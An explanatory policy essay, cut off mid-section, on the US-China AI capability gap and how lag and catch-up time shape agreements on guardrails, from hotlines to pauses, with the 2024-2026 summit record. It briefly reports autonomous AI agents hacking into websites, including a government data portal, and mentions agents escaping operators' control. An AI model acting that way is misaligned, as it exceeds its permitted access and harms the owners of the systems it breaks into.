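# The gap between US and Chinese AI and what it means for agreeing on guardrails

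## What the gap and the guardrails are

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers. Companies in both countries build general-purpose models that write, program, reason and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. Both governments treat AI as critical to their economies and armed forces. They also face some of the same dangers. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* lists attacks on infrastructure, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and AI agents that escape their operators' control. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump announced that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. He also says that the United States is ahead and China second. People who think about such agreements disagree over whether such a gap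 makes them easier or harder to reach.

### What Trump said

Trump has made the several parts of this claim at different times. He often says the US leads "by a lot". In August he told his former lawyer Michael Cohen in an interview that "we're leading China in AI by a lot", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. He used the phrase again on 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi, and this time drew a conclusion about cooperation from it. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

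In November he worded this a little differently, telling the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group in Shenzhen on the 19th that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes the remark at length. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but since 2026 the Trump administration has used it, or "SI", for AI in general. According to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, he said at the White House the next day that he and Xi had agreed to safeguards because "there really is no third place", and added, "Whoever wins, that side wins." *Transcript of Trump Press Conference After Asia Summit Trip, November 20, 2026*, a summary in the pro-Trump newsletter tierneyrealnewsnetwork, explicitly ranks the United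 States first and China second.

He spoke mainly about chips when discussing China's industry. He wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but he saw a drawback in that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He was conceding that China has a capable rival industry, but he didn't describe it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave a fuller description to a House committee in April (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He said that China's best models trailed by "several months or more" in overall performance, and that Chinese policymakers were also competing to make models cheap to run, get them into wide use, and put AI into machines. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging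 Face, a site where developers share models, and one Chinese company, Unitree, said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in a year. So "second" fairly describes China's place in the contest to build the strongest model, but not its place in some of the others.

Anews' *Trump says Nvidias new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete* (2026) quotes Trump as saying on 29 November that the United States was "10 years ahead of anybody because of that chip", meaning the Blackwell, an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia. As a claim about AI models, that is far outside any estimate his own officials have given.

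### The terms of the contest

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. American companies have far more compute than Chinese companies, and more money to buy it. Chan compares the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's plan to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. The US government also deliberately limits China's compute through export controls, in force since 2022, which restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them.

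Chinese developers have ways of building capable models with fewer resources. The most contentious is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the full cost of developing it. The US government accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, and the Chinese embassy has called such accusations baseless.

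The two industries also release their models differently. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, and whoever has them can run the model. Most leading American companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model, while many Chinese companies publish theirs. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and alter them, and the developer has no practical way to recall them.

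### Gap, lag and catch-up time

People who say China is "behind" may mean a difference in performance or in time. The capability gap is the difference between what the best American and the best Chinese models can do, for instance in their scores on the same test. The lag is how many months ago the leader (the country with the stronger frontier models) had models as capable as the follower's are now. US officials usually estimate the lag at about three to eight months, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

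The capability gap can widen while the lag stays the same, so an official who reports an unchanged lag and an engineer who reports a wider gap can both be right. In an invented example, the leader scores 100 on a test and has been gaining two points a month, and the follower scores 88. The capability gap is 12 points and the lag is six months, because the leader scored 88 six months ago. If the leader speeds up to four points a month and the follower stays six months behind, the gap will be 24 points after half a year.

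The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. Neither number measures it, because it depends on how fast the follower can improve alone. If our follower gains one point a month without a stronger rival to learn from, closing 12 points takes a year, double the lag. Distillation is one reason to expect the catch-up time to be longer than the lag, since a developer that learns partly from a stronger model's outputs has less to learn from as it draws level. The catch-up time is the relevant figure for any agreement that stops or slows the leader, but officials almost always quote the lag.

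### Five kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any agreed rule meant to reduce the risks of AI. The word covers commitments so different that "agreeing on guardrails" means little until somebody specifies which. Here are five kinds, ordered by how much each would affect who is ahead, from least to most:

1. Incident hotlines and the sharing of information about accidents.
2. Human control of nuclear and other major military decisions.
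3. Keeping dangerous models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups.
4. Testing models before release.
5. Caps on compute, or a pause in building stronger models.

A hotline is meant to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and it transfers no AI capability between the two countries. The Straits Times reports that security experts in both countries worry about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network or launching a military cyber operation, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether the act was deliberate. That problem is the same whether the American lead is three months or three years, and both governments want the hotline to work. The gap matters only if they share the technical cause of an accident as well as the fact that it happened, because the side with the better model may then reveal something about how it built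 it. Trump's September remark about not opening up is an objection to sharing those technical details. It is hardly an objection to a hotline, and Daily Sabah reports that he and Xi had agreed that same month to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

Human control of nuclear weapons forbids one use of AI and leaves each country free to build whatever models it likes. The country ahead in AI would, in principle, give up some speed if its systems could judge and act faster than its rival's but had to wait for a human to approve each step. It is hard to see who would want that speed in a nuclear launch. The experts' proposals would also keep humans in charge of consequential cyberattacks, where the sacrifice is more real and grows with the leader's advantage.

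The US and China mostly share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, since neither government gains when a stranger learns to make a pathogen. But the burden would fall unevenly, more because their companies have different business models than because Chinese AI is months behind. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't refuse users the way one that sells access can, so a strict rule would probably bar publication of the most capable models. Many Chinese companies have gained their users by publishing weights. For American companies, the burden would mainly be tighter security. They might even benefit overall, since some of the measures that keep criminals away from a closed model would also make it harder to distil.

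Testing a model before release delays it. If the tests take two months, the delay equals a quarter of an eight-month lead, or two-thirds of a three-month lead. If both countries test every model for equally long, their order doesn't change. But the natural way to write the rules is to apply them only above some level of ability. The leader's models reach that level first, so for a while only the leader has to wait. How much this sets the leader back depends largely on whether it is allowed to keep developing its next model, and using the current one internally, during the tests.

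The gap matters most for caps and pauses, because they directly limit the building of stronger models, and the details of their design determine which country benefits. In the earlier example with scores of 100 and 88, a pause that halts both countries on the same day preserves the gap for as long as it lasts, which suits the leader. A ceiling at 100 stops only the leader, so the lead disappears after one catch-up time. A real cap would probably apply to compute instead of scores, and developers could still improve their models by using the same chips more efficiently. Chan argues that Chinese laboratories have made efficiency more central to their research than American ones have, largely out of necessity. An equal cap on compute might therefore suit them.

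Cheating also does more harm at this end of the list. One party to an agreed pause could secretly resume development, which is called breakout. A leader that breaks out starts adding to its lead on the first day, while a follower needs one catch-up time to draw level. If that time is short, a modest amount of hidden work could put the follower ahead before anyone noticed. This is why negotiators put so much weight on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping its word. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told the Associated Press, in the story WFTV carried, that neither country has much incentive to restrict its own capabilities if it doubts that its competitor will do the same. Her point is a much stronger argument against a pause than against a hotline, which restricts nobody's capabilities.

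Caps and pauses are limits on development, meaning guardrails that slow or stop the building of stronger models. Testing is also a limit on development if a failed test can halt a model. The order of the list does not reflect how much harm each measure would prevent. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, while a pause could prevent a dangerous system from being built, so the measures that are easiest to agree on may not reduce the largest risks.

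It is unclear how far down the list either president means to go. In Shenzhen Trump opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", and a day later he announced the guardrails. The two statements are compatible if he means something close to a hotline. Daily Sabah reports that in the Shenzhen speech he also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that called for great care. Xi has asked for AI to stay "always under human control", with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. All of that could fit the upper part of the list, though "laws" could also include measures much further down. He has also said that AI development should not be one country's "solo performance", a position that clearly serves China's interests while it is in second place.

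### Four views of the bargain

Four positions compete over how the gap should shape a deal:

- One American camp would bargain only from a lead: keep the advantage or widen it first, and accept limits, if at all, when China has more reason to make concessions.
- Chinese critics object to any limit that would fix their country in second place; Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying China's Global Times, quotes experts who see containment of China behind both the American calls to slow down and the calls to press on.
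- Advocates of a verified slowdown would have the United States spend its lead, by offering to slow while it is still ahead if China accepts limits that both can check.
- Supporters of narrow cooperation would leave the order of the race alone and settle the measures that hardly touch it, whoever is in front.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Washington loses little bargaining power by waiting if its lead is growing, but if the lead is shrinking, an offer to trade it away loses value every month. The United States could slow down safely only if China would need a long time to catch up. Everyone except, perhaps, the supporters of hotlines also has a stake in whether inspectors or satellites could detect a breakout in time. The rest of the disagreement depends on what each camp fears most. "Whoever wins, that side wins" assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built.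 Someone who doubts that has much less reason to value the lead and much more reason to give some of it up.

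## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2024

Most of the official record on AI risk comes from five meetings. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the two countries' presidents have discussed the subject at four meetings since. The governments have usually published separate accounts, which often differ.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The US sent technical experts, who wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced systems, while China sent mainly diplomats, who raised the American export controls. American officials regarded the controls as a separate matter of national security, but the Chinese diplomats considered them part of the subject. Afterwards the White House said that it had raised misuse of AI, including by China, and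 the Chinese foreign ministry said that it had protested against the American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks.

Biden and Xi had more success in Lima that November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific countries. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Chinese AI policy newsletter aisafetychina, traces the statement to the Geneva talks.

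The statement falls under human control of major military decisions, near the top of the list of guardrails, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps leading up to it. An AI system may still sort satellite images, classify a radar track as a missile or not, and rank the possible responses for the person who decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in May 2026 that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. He proposed that the two countries write detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risk, and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

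The two governments did not build on the statement. According to aisafetychina, they held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after Geneva.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit, May 2026

An American model, Anthropic's Mythos, helped bring the subject back. It had found thousands of software flaws, and Anthropic withheld it from China. Whoever runs such a model first can repair the flaws it finds or exploit them, while everyone else who uses the same software has to wait. Chinese banks and ministries use much of the same software as American ones, so Beijing had reason to worry about a model it could not examine.

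Washington's problem was that its advantage might not last. If US officials' estimates of China's lag are right, a Chinese developer could match Mythos within a year and publish the weights. Any criminal group with enough computers could then run the Chinese model.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that Mythos shaped the May agenda. On 13 May, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on how the two powers might coexist. It cited Mythos as an example of AI advancing so fast that its risks had become a global issue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has been the main American voice on these talks, said they aimed to halt the "proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, which describes in general terms the worry Mythos raised.

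Beijing had described a wider agenda before the summit. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". The second phrase sounds more like testing models before release than keeping them from criminals.

The presidents agreed only that their governments would talk about AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, four days after Trump left, in reply to a question at a daily briefing. He said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he gave no agenda. Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and said they could start within four to eight weeks, a timetable that Beijing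 did not confirm.

The Beijing summit produced a forum but no guardrail. If the talks had followed Bessent's stated aim, they would have dealt with keeping dangerous models from non-state actors, which is in the middle of the list of guardrails.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the talks, Trump posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The post suggested that he would accept no new limits. Xi said publicly that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

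In their meeting, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi also asked that the two countries use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". He was probably thinking of the export controls. He proposed that they keep exchanging views on risks and benefits and work together against misuse. Xinhua reports that Trump replied that AI affects the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and its paraphrase of Trump is much warmer than what he told reporters two days later about not opening up while the US is in the lead.

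The AI agreements make up the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list of outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The American list is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost the same.

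The main difference is that the American text uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the presidents had agreed on the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general. But incidents involving superintelligence, as researchers use the word, would be far rarer than incidents involving AI, and a government that did not want to answer a call might use the ambiguity as an excuse.

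The incident channel should be the top-priority guardrail, but it is still mostly a plan. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not specify how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would call for its use. Before the summit, Bessent had given AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups as examples. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, raised other possibilities, including a stolen model and a market crash.

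The American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

A hotline would only partly solve this. Suppose the agents belong to an American company and the network is Chinese. The official who answers in Washington will know what the agents have been doing only if the company has noticed and told the government. The official in Beijing then has to believe the explanation, even though a real attacker would give the same one. Technical evidence would help, but the country with the more advanced AI may not want to share it.

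The two armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Officers might well use it if an autonomous weapon caused a clash, although it is not an AI measure.

### What Bessent wants from the dialogue

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his remarks. He wanted the dialogue to guard against risks the countries share and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the differences between them.

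Testing comes just before caps and pauses on the list, so this looks like a step towards the more demanding guardrails. It is a small step because Bessent was talking about methods. Chinese and American testers could compare ways of finding out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, while each country went on releasing models whenever it liked. Bessent did not propose a duty to test models or to hold back those that fail.

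Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway for such discussions. But he thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The Shenzhen summit, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's own position, not as a joint commitment. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole. In the agency's fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. Neither version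 mentions military AI.

The American side had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared, and the public knows its version mostly from what two men said the next day. At the White House, Trump said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super", and announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he set no date for negotiating them. KJZZ noted that this was a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China, and that he made it while technology outages were causing him trouble at home. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) had used the phrase "minimum guardrails" the day before, but the site is a weak source and did not say what the minimum was.

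Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both statements. The first would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second would allow the drone to choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation.

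Even the narrow version goes beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed. American officials have not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike, a question the Czech outlet raised. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

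A human in the loop may also decide very little, for example if an officer has only a few seconds to approve a strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. He supported the understanding but warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make.

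A more basic weakness is that the agreement rests on Bessent's word. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Yet the leaders did issue a declaration that day with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and Beijing may have preferred to leave the military part unwritten. Bessent may also have presented a friendly exchange as an agreement. Trump's "joint guardrails" may be this understanding or something further.

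It is also unclear whether the dialogue has begun. Both September texts include a promise to hold the "next" exchange in November, which suggests that officials counted some earlier contact as the first. The Korea Times took the "next" exchange to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor the reports of Bessent's interview describe a separate session of officials or experts.

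### Whether any of it slows development

The table sets each result against the list of guardrails in the previous section.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Form | Kind of guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Separate statements | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts | Human control of military decisions |
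| Beijing, May 2026 | Promise of a dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Both governments' lists of outcomes | Hotline and sharing of information |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent's interview | Human control of military decisions |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference | Unknown |

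Every result whose content is known is in the upper part of the list. None of them requires a company in either country to delay a model, shrink a training run or keep its weights private. The military understanding might slightly reduce the incentive to build faster systems for the battlefield, but only if it is binding, and nobody has explained how it would be. Bessent presented it as a merit that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, made a similar point to Global Times, saying that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

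The measures that do affect the pace are ones each country takes alone. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Washington was trying to slow China and did not negotiate the move. The newest American safety measure is also domestic. On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed an AI accord with the administration, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These commitments may slow the companies somewhat, but they don't limit how capable a model may be and don't involve China.

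The pattern holds, with Trump's unspecified guardrails as the one possible exception. The gap may explain it, since Trump gave the American lead as his reason for not opening up, but other explanations fit the record about as well. Governments that distrust each other usually begin with the least demanding commitments, and neither has a tested way to verify a limit on development. Trump also dislikes AI regulation in general and might refuse a cap whether China were level or far behind. Biden was more willing to regulate, yet his results were similarly modest. The United States was ahead at all five meetings, so there is no case of bargaining between equals to compare them with.

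Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written text from that meeting would show whether the "joint guardrails" include any rules developers would have to follow.

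## The American case for bargaining only from a lead

Many American officials and analysts think the United States should negotiate with China over AI only while it is clearly ahead. The view has two main versions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and President Trump treat the lead as the country's protection, and will discuss almost anything that does not reduce that lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wants a much larger lead because he thinks it would eventually push Beijing to accept real limits. Both versions would limit China's supply of American chips, but McGuire hopes this will lead to an agreement, and it is not clear that the administration does.

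### The administration's version

Bessent made the argument most directly on 14 May, during the Beijing summit. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the two countries could hold "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that he also called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the US lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails.

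In September Bessent told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". If China pulled away, he added, "nothing else would matter", including the defence budget. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he may have been exaggerating for effect. But he has been consistent. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes him telling a House committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this".

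Trump's version is blunter. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to India Today's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). The next day he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A week later he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" on social media before his talks with Xi on 24 September, presumably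 meaning that the Department of Justice can prosecute misuse after it happens.

Trump would accept some rules. After the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent seems a little more cautious. The Los Angeles Times reports that the administration is divided over how far to regulate, and that Bessent favours modest, voluntary guardrails.

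### Why it allows a hotline and not a pause

On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could agree with China on military AI while competing with it to lead in the technology. He called these "two very different" matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He said that foreign models, most of them Chinese, were multiplying and were behind every AI-based attack. The best defence, he said, was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

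On this view, a lead gives defenders time to repair flaws. Companies with access to Mythos, for example, could start fixing the flaws it found before attackers had anything comparable. In the spring, Amodei estimated that Chinese models would need six to twelve months to match it, according to Tech Times (2026).

A hotline does not shorten the time for repairs. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that the September dialogue and incident channel neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. Bessent thinks the same of the military understanding. A rule that slowed American laboratories, however, could shorten that time. The administration can therefore accept guardrails near the top of the list in the first section and refuse the ones at the bottom.

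The administration is also not really bargaining with its lead. Neither Trump nor Bessent has said how large a lead the United States would need before accepting a limit on development. By the administration's reasoning, American companies have to hurry if the lead shrinks, and the policy is working and needs no change if it grows.

Bessent's account of the danger is wrong in one respect, because American models also help attackers. On 10 September Anthropic reported that foreign actors, some in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models in cyber operations, and Google found similar attempts with Gemini, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Staying at the frontier does not protect anyone from the misuse of frontier models and may make it worse.

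The need for repair time is a good argument against a limit that slows only the United States, but not against a pause that stops both countries on the same day. During such a pause, China would not reach the level of the latest American models, and defenders would have longer to fix the flaws those models had found. Bessent could make a much better argument against a pause by objecting that China would cheat and nobody would notice in time, but that objection is about verification rather than repair time.

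A scholar of technology and international relations, writing in The Conversation, goes further and argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too. One possible reason is that Chinese developers who use distillation would have no newer American models to learn from. If so, Trump is overestimating how much ground the US would lose to China by slowing down, though he would still be right that China could use the time to come closer.

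### McGuire's argument

McGuire has worked on both arms control and AI. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term, and led policy on AI and China at Joe Biden's National Security Council. He set out his case on 13 May, as Trump arrived in Beijing. Unlike Trump, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, accepts that the two countries will need to cooperate in the long run, because a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both. But he thinks Beijing would not negotiate in good faith now. His reasoning runs as follows:

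1. China's leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. He cites Geneva in 2024, where the Chinese diplomats complained about export controls.
2. China was about eight months behind, a gap it believed it could close. It would therefore refuse any limit that stopped it from closing the gap.
3. If it did sign, the United States could not verify the agreement and China would probably break it. McGuire considers its record on arms control commitments poor, and notes that Chinese military strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms talks for weakening the Soviet Union.
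4. So the United States has to change China's situation before it can expect a serious agreement.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's team in Geneva, supports the first step. He said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the American side had taken its mandate seriously while the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". But one meeting more than two years ago is weak evidence for a general rule about Beijing.

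McGuire sees three ways to change China's situation:

- **Loosen the controls.** Washington could let China catch up, then hope that it kept its promises and did not use its new capabilities against the United States.
- **Apply maximum pressure.** Washington could tighten export controls until the gap was much wider.
- **Wait for a crisis.** An AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis might frighten Beijing into putting safety first.

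He rejects loosening controls because it relies on China's goodwill, and he thinks waiting is a gamble on the right kind of disaster happening, which leaves pressure as the remaining option. He argues that the existing controls have slowed China, but Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American tools. He expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. He thinks the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24 if Washington closed the loopholes.

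In the last and most original step of the argument, McGuire argues that if China saw a wide and rapidly growing gap, and saw American AI as a grave threat to its security, it would welcome talks that put "even modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". China would have little leverage in those talks. It would also be more likely to comply with an agreement, because it would expect the United States, with its superior models, to catch and punish any cheating.

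McGuire did not want Trump to come home with an agreement. He wanted the talks to cover only safety, not export controls, which he wanted the US to make much tighter at the same time. He compared this with the Cold War, when the Americans and Soviets negotiated but never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

He restated the case on 24 September in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, where he put the American lead at six months to a year. His main addition is the historical claim that no state has signed an arms control agreement that made it lose its overall lead in a critical technology, and that no trailing state has accepted limits on such a technology before deciding that it had lost the race. He concludes that Washington must convince Beijing that China cannot catch up.

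One of McGuire's predictions already looks doubtful. He wrote in May that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", the only military capability that both countries would willingly keep AI out of. Six months later Bessent announced an understanding that covered all major military operations. There is still no published text, and on the narrow reading neither army gives up much, so the announcement is only weak evidence against his prediction.

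McGuire thinks that China distrusts arms control and would have to be pushed into it. According to a more pessimistic analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, Beijing has "a strong preference" for arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. If that is right, a Chinese signature has little value whatever the size of the gap, and only McGuire's points about detection and punishment still matter.

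### Licensed chips and the purpose of the lead

The two versions differ most visibly over the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip and the best one China can buy under licence. By mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, on condition that a quarter of the revenue went to the US Treasury. McGuire counts such purchases among the loopholes. Bessent told CNBC in November that he expected no change in the policy, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

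This matters less for now because China has bought few of the licensed chips. Tech Times reported in May that Nvidia had delivered none and that Beijing seemed to be discouraging purchases. In November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times. But the licences show what the administration is prepared to sell. Trump has argued that if the United States refuses to sell chips, China will make its own. McGuire would reply that China cannot make nearly enough, and that each chip it buys helps it stay close to the United States in AI.

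Both sides want to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule on this on 16 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). McGuire had listed this loophole in May, and in a July interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he urged the government to cut China off from American computing power. Bessent defended the rule by saying it made no sense to ban the sale of chips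 that Chinese companies could simply rent outside China, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. McGuire could make much the same argument about selling the H200, since a chip does the same work whether it is rented or bought.

Trump also wants to protect his relationship with Xi, and he weighs restrictions against a trade truce rather than running a maximum-pressure campaign. The day the rule came out, he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed other chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it", he said, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

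The dispute over chips reflects a disagreement about what the lead is for. Bessent thinks the present lead is enough to make talks worthwhile, while McGuire thinks it is too small to get anything important from them. McGuire would give up part of a larger lead to secure limits that Trump has so far refused to consider.

### Whether the leader would sign

McGuire gives a reason for China to sign an agreement when it is 24 months behind the United States, but he says much less about why the United States would sign with that lead.

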